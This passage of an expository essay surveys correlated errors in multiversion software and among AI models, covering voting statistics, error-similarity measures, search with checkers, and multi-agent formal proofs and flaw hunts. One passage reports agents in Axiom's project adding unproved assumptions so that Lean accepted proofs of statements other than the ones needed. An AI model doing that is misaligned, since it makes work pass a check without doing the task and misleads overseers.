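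(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

A calculation that assumes independence includes only the square of the average difficulty and omits the variance. In the vote of copies, the average difficulty is 0.3 and its variance is 0.04, so two copies are both wrong on 13% of the questions rather than 9%. The programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which is very unlikely in practice.

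When failures are rare, even small differences in difficulty between inputs make a majority vote much less reliable. Eckhardt and Lee describe a hypothetical case in which the average program fails on one input in 5,000, and even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because some inputs are harder than others, reaching that rate takes 17 programs.

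A vote among very many programs fails on the inputs that more than half of all programmers would handle incorrectly. If such inputs exist, adding programs can eventually make the vote less accurate, as adding copies did in the earlier table. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the vote was most accurate with seven programs. In another, which they thought unlikely in practice, a vote of any size was less accurate than a single program.

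The statistical model may fit copies of an AI model better than it fits people. It treats programmers as random draws from one population, which is a simplification because their teachers, employers and experience vary in ways nobody controls. Copies with the same weights, prompt and tools are random draws from one distribution, as long as they don't communicate. An operator could also measure the difficulty of each input directly by running the AI model on it many times, which would be far too expensive with programmers.

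### Making programs differ on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, for example in different programming languages. An input that is hard with one method may be easy with another. The probability that a program written by method A and one written by method B both fail is

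(average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. Suppose half the inputs are dates and half are prices. Programs written by method A fail on 20% of dates and no prices, and programs written by method B fail on 20% of prices and no dates. Each program fails on 10% of all inputs, so two programs would fail together on 1% if their failures were independent. Two separately written A programs fail together on 2%, but an A program and a B program never fail together.

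Programs can therefore do better, at least in theory, than they would if they failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, doubt that anyone could justify relying on this in a real project. Littlewood and Miller used Knight and Leveson's data to estimate the correlation between difficulties and found it was positive, though a rather contrived comparison gave a negative one.

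Using different methods can still help when their failures are positively correlated. If both methods produce equally reliable programs and either program can prevent an accident on its own, such as by shutting down a reactor, using both methods is always at least as good on average as using one method twice. But if method B produces much worse programs than A, two A programs may be safer than a mixed pair, even though A and B fail on different inputs.

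Majority votes are less predictable. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for how best to choose methods for a vote of three, and Littlewood and colleagues warn that using different methods can make such a vote worse. For example, suppose three programs answer 100 yes/no questions. The first gets questions 1 and 2 wrong, the second 2 and 3, and the third 1 and 3. Each program makes two mistakes, but the majority makes three, because two programs are wrong on each of those questions. Three identical copies of any one program would make only two. At least one of the three different programs answers each question correctly, though, so someone able to check the answers could get all 100 right.

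### Are several versions worth the cost?

Extra versions of a program can improve reliability even when their errors aren't independent. Littlewood and colleagues report that votes of three of Knight and Leveson's programs were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. But some votes of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a customer buying one system can't judge it by the average.

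Hatton (1997) argued in *N-version design versus one good version* that several versions are more reliable than one carefully written version and cheaper in the long run, especially where failures are expensive. This is hard to settle with the students' programs. If careful testing removes unusual mistakes first, the mistakes left in well-tested programs will mostly be shared, and voting will improve reliability less. But each further mistake in a single program is harder to find, so beyond some point the money may be better spent on another version.

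Regulators expect the most dangerous aircraft failures to occur less than about once in a billion hours of flight. Two systems that each failed once in 30,000 hours would be enough if they failed independently, but Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence at this level.

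Airbus used separately written software on the A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because doing so would have restricted communication between software engineers and the engineers who designed the rest of the system. Boeing considered that communication an important protection against mistakes in the requirements, which can affect every version. Keeping groups apart to preserve their differences can make it harder for them to correct a misunderstanding.

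AI models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They asked agents running on each of 23 models to write the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 initial tests. Of these, 27 never failed in the next million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs had the same geometrical mistake. They needed the smallest circle that encloses three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

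On average, a single program failed 387 times and a vote of three failed 131 times. This comparison overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the average program failed about 173 times. Voting protected well against picking the bad program but less well against shared mistakes. Nearly a third of the groups of three still failed at least once, and the worst group failed 419 times. These groups combined different models or languages, so the experiment doesn't show how well a vote among copies of one model would do.

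In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected programs written by 12 models for 224 contest-style problems and removed those that failed basic tests. A single remaining program passed all the other tests 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a vote of three and 91% for a vote of five. Votes of five achieved 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, but only 24% when all five programs came from the same model.

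Groups of five programs from one model were nevertheless more reliable (94%) than mixed groups (91%). This is probably because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests, so they supplied more of the single-model groups. An operator with one strong model and several weak ones could therefore get better results from five copies of the strong model, even though voting helps copies less than it helps a mixed group.

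## How alike the errors of language models are

Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, both among copies of one model and among models from different companies. Some of their measures give high scores even to people who guess at random.

### Thirty copies of one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič made the most detailed measurements of copies of one model. They used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Their main test had 529 questions, with answers ranging from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰. Fifteen open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) gave 2.51 million answers, more than 300 per model for each question. Each team had 2 to 30 members, all copies of one model with the same prompt.

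A single huge guess would dominate an ordinary average, so Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in orders of magnitude. A guess ten times too high has an error of 1, and a guess a hundred times too low has an error of −2. Suppose the true answer is 1,000,000 and three copies guess 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000. Their errors are about −2.3, −2 and −1.7. The copies share an error of −2, and their private errors are −0.3, 0 and 0.3. Averaging the guesses on this scale gives 10,000, which is still a hundred times too low.

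For the median model, the part of the error that its copies shared made up 90.6% of the variance of the errors. This shared error was typically 2.64 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 440. The error of a team of thirty copies was lower than the average error of a single copy by a median of 1.7%, and by no more than 5.4% for any model. If every answer had been just as far from the truth but in a random direction, teams of thirty would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

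On any one question, the private errors of two teammates were nearly independent, with a correlation between −0.01 and 0.03. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) likewise found no detectable pattern in the questions that a model got right or wrong together, as long as the model drew every answer independently. A pattern appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the worked examples in the prompt.

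In the Fermi estimates, the shared error depended on the prompt as well as the weights. Some teams had an older version of the prompt and some a newer one, and for one model this alone raised the correlation between teammates' errors by as much as 0.65. The newer prompt reduced the average error by 0.20 orders of magnitude, several times as much as using thirty copies did.

How alike the errors are also depends on the questions. In a separate test of only 15 questions, the models estimated how many objects were in a container, and the true answers ranged from 13 to 382. The shared part was 76% of the variance, and one model's teams of thirty reduced its error by 21.7%. The 90.6% figure comes partly from mixing questions that the models can answer quite well with others on which they are wrong by many orders of magnitude.

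### Attempts to remove the shared error

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let teammates read each other's answers and revise their own twice. In teams of five, the typical disagreement fell by 93%, but the shared error changed by less than 1%. The team's final error was 2.1% lower than a single copy's, and the team generated fifteen times as much text. Agents that revised their answers without seeing anybody else's improved by about as much. A software fault garbled the teammates' numbers that some agents saw, but leaving out the affected teams didn't change the result. Judged by how well the team agreed, the answers would have seemed far more trustworthy after the discussion, although they were hardly more accurate.

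Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1 made the answers more than four times as spread out, but changed team error by about 1% at most. Mixing models helped more. A team of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made of copies of just one of those models had on average. But of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried, none was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

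All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, so their guesses were skewed towards roughly a million. This tendency explained only 17% of the shared error. A simple correction learned from questions with known answers removed each model's general tendency to guess too high or too low, but left the errors on particular questions almost unchanged. In a smaller test, with only one model and 150 questions, skipping one layer of the model's network cut the error of a team of its copies by about 11%. The change made each copy more accurate rather than making the copies differ from one another.

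These were small models by the standards of late 2026, with 3 to 72 billion weights, and they ran with extended reasoning switched off. With one of the prompts, they had to give the answer before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't influence the answer. A stronger model that breaks the problem into steps might do so differently each time, which would make its copies' errors less alike, or it might take the same wrong step every time. The experiment can't show which is more likely, and it tested only numerical estimates.

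Copies of one model can make different mistakes when a task can be failed in many ways. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) examined formal specifications, which state exactly what a program should do. When two attempts by the same model were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning about 25% of the time on one set of tasks and 10% on another. These figures cover only cases in which both attempts failed, so they don't measure how often copies fail on the same task.

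### Different models, same wrong answers

The largest comparison of different models is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

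Models from the same company agreed more, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one. Models with the same basic architecture agreed about 8 points more on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. On the smaller leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair.

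The chance levels of 33% and 13% assume that all wrong options are equally attractive, which is rarely true. If a test asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Lima and Oslo, two people who get it wrong will probably both say Sydney, even if they have never met and have little in common. Agreement above chance shows only that models don't pick wrong answers at random, not that they think alike.

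This measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question, because it covers only questions that both got wrong. On yes/no questions, it would always be 100%, because each has only one wrong answer. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes/no questions about writing systems. The important result there is that all four failed together, since their wrong answers had to match.

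### Adjusting for accuracy

A measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) takes account of both. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It applies to multiple-choice questions, where a model gives each option a probability. Suppose a test has four options per question, and half the questions are easy. On the easy ones, two models each give the right option a probability of 1. On the hard ones, each gives 0.4 to the right option and 0.6 to the same wrong one.

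The first step is to calculate how often the models would agree if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. They always agree on the easy questions, and on the hard ones they agree with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. The average, 0.76, is called the observed agreement.

The second step is to calculate how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Each model gives the right option an average probability of 0.7. CAPA assumes that an unrelated model would give the right option 0.7 on every question and divide the remaining 0.3 equally among the three wrong ones. Two such models agree with probability

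0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3)/3 = 0.52.

Finally, CAPA is the agreement beyond this expected level, as a share of the most there could be:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

A CAPA score of 0 means two models agree as often as unrelated ones would, and 1 means they agree completely. Unlike a plain count of matching answers, CAPA doesn't rise just because both models are usually right. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which a correlation between errors does not.

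In the example, though, the two models choose independently on every question. If they had spread the 0.6 evenly over the three wrong options, the observed agreement would have been 0.64 and CAPA 0.25. Half the score of 0.5 therefore comes from the tempting option, and the other half from the same questions being hard for both models. CAPA combines these effects in one number, and it can't show whether the cause lies in the models or in the questions.

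Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models had higher CAPA scores. The scores were only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's output.

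Part of the trend may reflect a shift from guessing to making more informed mistakes. *ADAGE* (2026) tested models on analogies in several languages. In Arabic, wrong options that nearly fitted accounted for 34.4% of the errors, and randomly chosen ones for 26.9%. In Amharic, where the models did little better than chance, the errors were spread almost evenly. A plausible wrong answer can mislead a model only if the model has learned something about the subject, just as a person must have heard of Sydney to mistake it for Australia's capital.

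### Newer models

The models in both studies are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models had to pick the better of two answers to a question. The table gives the results for 400 pairs.

| Group | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
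| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models came from different companies, but their errors were at least as similar as those of the three Gemini models. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open-weight one was only 0.07. This supports the trend Goel and colleagues reported and suggests that a team of the best models from three companies is little more diverse than copies of one.

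But mistakes in the answer key could produce much the same numbers. Suppose the key marks the worse answer as better in 4% of pairs, and each leading model independently makes mistakes on another 4%. The models would appear to be about 92% accurate, and the correlation between their errors would be about 0.46, nearly all of it due to the key. The correlation between a leading model's errors and those of a model that is right 66% of the time would be about 0.09. Both correlations are close to the real ones.

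Hossain and colleagues checked for this by reversing up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation hardly changed. But they did so on the small models, which make so many real mistakes that a few bad labels make little difference. Their check on difficulty has a similar weakness, because it used the small models' errors to measure how hard each pair was, and those errors are a poor guide to which pairs are hard for the leading models. Somebody would still have to look through the pairs that all three leading models got wrong.

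On another 300 pairs, from a data set about safety, the three leading models matched the labels only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. A few wrong labels can't explain so many shared errors, but the models may have shared a reasonable opinion that the labellers did not.

Choosing models from different companies makes their errors only slightly less alike. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them on a mixture of tests. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Hossain and colleagues found no consistent effect of family among the open-weight models.

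### When every model fails

Correlations between pairs of models don't show how often all the models in a group miss the same question. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. In one case, all three miss the first question, and each also misses a different one of the other three. In another case, a different pair misses each of the first three questions, and no model misses the fourth. In both cases, any two models have exactly one missed question in common, so the correlations are the same. But only the first case has a question that none of the models answers correctly.

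Chen therefore counted the problems that every model got wrong. In a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 5.2%. A statistical model that used the correlations between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. In programming, every model failed on the same 7.9% of tasks.

The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, and a program graded the answers. If the answer key was wrong, or the program didn't recognise the form of a correct answer, the problem would count as a failure by all 67 models. This is plausible because Chen had to regrade every answer after finding that an earlier grading program had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

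A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the right answer is present in the group, but the group has no way of picking it out.

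But at least one of 15 people guessing at random would get the right answer on 98.7% of such questions, so the figure of 98.4% is not evidence of hidden knowledge. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, for 12.7% of them no model gave the right answer.

Majority voting was clearly more accurate than the average model, which was right on about 75% of the questions, although Manrique and colleagues say that voting doesn't help. If the models had made independent mistakes, a vote of 15 with that accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time. Shared errors therefore removed much of the possible gain, and including the weaker models made the group less accurate than its best member.

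Manrique and colleagues also report that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure would overstate the similarity if it includes questions that only one model missed. They found that models of similar ability gave the most similar answers, whichever company made them. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Much of this follows from accuracy alone, because two models that are usually right will usually agree.

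### Forecasts

Forecasting seems a good test of independence, because nobody can copy the answer from a textbook. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research that Spiro cites puts the correlation between human forecasters at typically 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

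This calculation makes errors correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Every error is therefore zero or negative when the answer is "yes" and zero or positive when it is "no". Suppose half the questions turn out "yes" and two people each choose a random number between 0 and 1 for every question. Their errors have a correlation of 0.75, so a correlation of 0.77 is weak evidence of shared thinking. The human figures may also come from a different kind of error.

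Spiro has better evidence that the models share a bias. All three overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Some of the outcomes were also probably in the models' training data. Spiro removed the questions on which all three models were both right and extremely confident, and the correlation stayed about the same. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, avoided the problem by using 94 questions that were settled only after all 15 models he tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had been trained. The small models' average forecast had 36% more error than the large models' on a set that included older questions, but only 9% more on the 94 new ones. Leaked answers can therefore make strong models look better than they are, and also make them look alike, because they were all trained on the same outcomes.

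Douven then trained a program to combine the 15 forecasts. It gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', while a model's accuracy had almost no effect on its weight. This fits the theory that independent errors are valuable, but the forecasts were very poor. The simple average had a mean squared error of 0.313, whereas answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The trained program scored 0.241, only slightly better than answering 50%.

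### Why models make the same mistakes

The obvious explanation for shared errors is that the models train on the same text. Most large models learn from much of the public internet, which contains mistakes, so models built separately by different companies can learn the same false claim. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models can repeat factual errors from their training data, though later training removes some common misconceptions.

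Spiro looked for signs that the models had learned their biases from human writing by comparing them with the biases of human forecasters. The models overestimated "yes" most on questions about technology, by about 25 percentage points. People who made forecasts before ChatGPT was available also overestimated "yes" most on technology. Across five subjects, the two sets of biases had a correlation of 0.87. Learning from human writing would explain this, but a correlation across only five subjects can easily arise by chance, and in the later questions it was −0.28.

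Language models could also share errors because they have similar internal representations, the patterns of numbers that a network produces as it processes text. Kim and colleagues suggest this explanation and mention research in which people translated one model's representations into another's. If two networks treat the same situations as similar, they should make similar mistakes in unfamiliar ones. But models may have similar representations because they learned from the same text, so this is not necessarily a separate explanation. To distinguish the two, researchers could train models of the same design on texts that don't overlap and compare their errors.

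Some shared errors come from flaws in the test. Among the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test, two depended on a document that the models hadn't received, and one concerned a court ruling from after their training. Another had a self-contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)". *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) similarly notes that when many students choose the same wrong answer, they may share a misconception, but the question may also be flawed.

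Fortuna and Bertalanič found possible mistakes in the reference answers to 5.5% of their Fermi questions, and removing those questions made little difference. That is reassuring for models that are often wrong by a factor of several hundred. But mistakes in the test account for a larger share of the apparent errors of more accurate models, so measurements on the best models need the most careful checking. This may also explain part of why more accurate models appear to make more similar errors.

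The effect of tempting wrong options is easier to allow for. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, it used the other 36 models to estimate how likely two wrong answers to the same question were to match. If almost all the wrong answers to a question are "Sydney", two more models that answer "Sydney" don't count as unusually similar. Pairs of models still shared more errors than expected, by an average of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

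Most of that excess probably comes from models failing on the same questions, because the comparison with the other 36 models already accounts for the usual agreement on wrong answers. The comparison also hides any misconception that all 38 models share, because it can't distinguish a shared false belief from a tempting wrong option.

Tieman and Markou also found a way to predict which models would fail together. They collected each model's answers to 100 open-ended requests and measured how much space a program saved by compressing two models' answers together instead of separately. A large saving means the two texts share many patterns. After an adjustment for how often each character appeared, the excess was 0.086 for the fifth of pairs with the least similar patterns and 0.167 for the fifth with the most similar. Similarity in meaning predicted almost nothing. An operator could use this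 method to choose models for a team without access to their weights or training data, but Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether teams chosen this way give better answers.

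## Searching for solutions with many copies

A group doesn't need to vote if a proof checker or a set of software tests can pick out one success among 999 failures. Extra copies can then help far more than they do in a vote.

### Coverage

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, whatever happens in the other attempts. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

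1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 300 attempts | 30,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 3% | 95% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each attempt independently has a probability p of success, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts. If p is zero, no number of copies helps, but an operator can't easily tell a tiny chance from none. After 300 straight failures, p is probably below 1%, but it could be 0.1% or zero.

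A majority vote wastes rare successes. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, about three of 300 attempts will be right, and the other 297 can easily outvote them.

Coverage is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured it for Codex, an early programming model, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open model real bug reports from software projects, and coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time, using a stronger model, solved 43% with one attempt. Coverage also kept rising on mathematics problems, where they had no automatic checker, but the accuracy of majority voting stopped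 improving after a few hundred attempts.

Two models with the same average success rate can gain very different amounts from extra copies. Suppose each solves 10% of problems at the first attempt, but one has a 10% chance on every problem, while the other always solves the same tenth and never solves the rest. With 100 copies, the first model solves nearly every problem and the second still solves 10%. Real models fall in between, with a few easy problems, many hard ones and some that may be impossible for them.

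The checker also has to be reliable, because more attempts make it more likely that a wrong answer will pass. If a set of tests passes one wrong program in a thousand, 3,000 attempts at a problem that no copy can solve have a 95% chance of producing at least one wrong program that passes.

### Sharing partial results

The formula treats each attempt as separate, but copies can build on each other's successes. Suppose a problem needs three ideas, and a copy has a 1% chance of finding each. A copy working alone finds all three once in a million attempts, so 900 separate copies have less than a 0.1% chance of solving the problem. Now suppose a checker can confirm each idea as soon as a copy finds it. If 300 copies look for the first idea, 300 for the second and 300 for the third, each group has about a 95% chance of finding its idea, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.95³, or about 86%.

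Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, compared copies of a model working separately with teams of copies that shared findings through a folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, a team solved as many tasks as a group of separate copies four times its size, and the advantage grew with team size. But the largest teams still solved only about 8% of the tasks.

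The researchers saw similar gains on two problems with a precise score. Four communicating agents scored 0.922 at packing irregular shapes tightly, compared with 0.893 for the best of four separate agents and a previous record of 0.894. Another team of four shrank a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best separate agent's program and 2,461 bytes for the best human solution.

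Park and colleagues found that agents working separately may do better when computing power is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress. This fits the example of the three ideas. Reading each other's notes uses part of the agents' computing budget, and if they can't tell whether an advance is real, sharing it may only lead them all to pursue the same wrong idea.

Dividing one job among a team brings a different kind of benefit, which may be small. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on a programming benchmark, both alone and as leaders of teams they assembled themselves. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents. Only one of the four comparisons, with GPT 6 Sol at medium reasoning effort, showed a statistically significant difference in score. Letting a single agent reason for longer is often a reasonable alternative.

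### Fermat's Last Theorem

Formal mathematics suits large teams particularly well because the checker can verify every intermediate step as well as the final answer. Once the proof language Lean verifies a lemma, any agent can use it without trusting whoever proved it.

Anthropic used this approach in August 2026, when dozens of agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. In 11 days, the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean code and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

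A checker alone was not enough, because in the first attempts agents lost track of what the others had done and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the final proof still came from those attempts. The work went better on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, helped to build (DAPLab, 2026). Prove2Me keeps a map of the statements that the project needs. An agent can split a hard statement into smaller ones, and other agents can look up which of these are still unproved. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can find and reuse it.

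The map shows agents whether another agent has already proved a lemma and whether the lemma is still needed. Lean can reject bad proofs, but it doesn't provide this information.

People contributed little during the work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and sometimes told the agents what to prioritise. But the agents relied heavily on earlier work by mathematicians. They followed a published version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, used Lean's large public library of mathematics and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects. They were working out the details of an argument that people already knew to be sound, so very few steps can have been impossible.

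Kevin Buzzard, who leads a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that the result taught us nothing about mathematics, only about what formalisation can now do. So it is weak evidence on whether a large team of copies can find an argument that nobody has thought of.

The agents usually checked whether a statement was true before trying to prove it, which caught several false statements early. On the third day, one agent planned a proof that relied on a false claim about the denominators in a series, and dropped the plan when another agent pointed out the error. Later, an agent approved a step that depended on cancelling a term, and another showed that the cancellation wasn't valid. Copies of one model can evidently notice each other's mistakes. However, Claude chose most of the published excerpts,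 so readers can't tell from them how often a mistake got past every copy until Lean rejected it.

The finished proof contains a lot of duplication. In a review of its own work, Claude estimated that about 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files are exact copies of ones in other files. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The main cause was probably the way the project divided the work, though similar habits of thought may have contributed. The agents proved each statement in isolation, so an agent that needed a small helping lemma often wrote it again. This let many agents work at once without waiting for each other, but it also led to a proof that takes almost six hours to check on a powerful computer.

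The later team of 1,000 agents used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof one seventh as long. Martin reports that this team had only general-purpose tools, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing it. But besides its newer model and finished lemmas, it started with a list of 60 statements to prove, which amounted to an outline of the argument. There is also no good comparison with a smaller team, because more than half of the runs with 100 agents, which shared one machine, had to stop or restart when the machine ran out of memory or other resources.

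### The enormous theorem

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math completed an even longer formal proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, much as the periodic table lists the chemical elements. Around a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

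*数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, describes how Axiom organised the work. The company first drew up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Agents claimed the tasks from a public list. Some agents split theorems into parts, some searched for existing results, some wrote proofs, and others reviewed statements or merged code. Mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles.

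Early on, agents kept proving something slightly different from what the project needed. In the publication's analogy, an agent asked to prove that a bridge can carry heavy lorries would add the assumption that the piers were strong enough. Lean accepted such proofs because the conclusion did follow from the assumption. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines built on unproved assumptions. Lean is about as reliable as a checker can be, but it checks only that a proof establishes its own statement, so somebody still has to check that the statement is the one the project needs.

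On 13 October, dozens of agents worked all day and completed only one milestone. The remaining tasks were so large that the agents kept producing new proofs without knowing whether they were getting closer to the goal. Axiom split the tasks into smaller ones and required agents to explain how the pieces would fit together. Adding more agents would probably not have helped, because they would also have had no way to measure progress.

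The agents also found that a 1986 paper had relied on a false claim about a family of groups. The theorem it supported was still true, but this part of the proof needed a new argument. Axiom consulted two experts, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and a theory that Solomon had developed in the 1970s provided the key idea. The agents then used it to prove a new result that filled the gap. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter argument that didn't need the new result.

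*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 human contributors, and about 1.2 million lines came from an earlier formalisation. Axiom also used a changing mixture of models that it hasn't named, so the project is good evidence for large searches with a checker but weak evidence about copies of one model.

Only a limited number of agents can work at once on a proof this long, because some statements depend on others. A team at Tsinghua University used AI to formalise part of the same classification. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that working on independent tasks in parallel made the system 4.2 times as fast. One of its theorems rested on 30,298 statements, including a chain of 458 that each depended on the one before, the longest such chain. If every statement took equally long, the speed-up could not exceed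 30,298/458, or about 66 times, however many agents took part.

### Searching for software flaws

Searching for security flaws is more open-ended than formalising a known proof, because nobody knows how many flaws there are or where they are. Anthropic gave 45 agents running on its Mythos Preview model a shared forum and asked them to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266. Separate agents running on the same model, each assigned a particular part of the code, found 21. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets.

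The coordinating agents found almost 13 times as many flaws as the separate ones, but they also generated 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million. Per token, they found about three times as many flaws. This comparison still favors the coordinating agents, because Anthropic had told the separate agents to look in the core parts of the projects, and roughly half of the coordinating agents' finds lay outside those parts. Within the core code, the two methods needed a similar number of tokens per flaw.

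The coordinating agents may have done well simply because they could search wherever flaws were easiest to find. That freedom may be an advantage of coordination, or it may be something Anthropic could also have given to agents working separately. To find out, Anthropic would have to give both groups the same code and budget.

The counts also depend on an imperfect checker. The coordinating agents reviewed each other's findings, and another AI agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was real and new. If that agent shared the others' misconceptions, some of the 266 may not be real flaws.

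The small overlap is encouraging for anyone who wants to run many copies. The coordinating agents missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, even though both groups ran on the same model and the coordinating agents were free to search the same code. The coordinating agents also kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, so they were not yet mainly repeating themselves. Looking at different code may be enough to make copies search differently.

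### Looking in the same place

Copies given the same open-ended instruction have less to make them differ. When 18 of 30 agents gave their branches the same name, at least 35% of all possible pairs matched, about as often as if each agent had picked at random from fewer than three names. A shared name is harmless, but over half of the agents in another group built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic pictures by calculating the paths of light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

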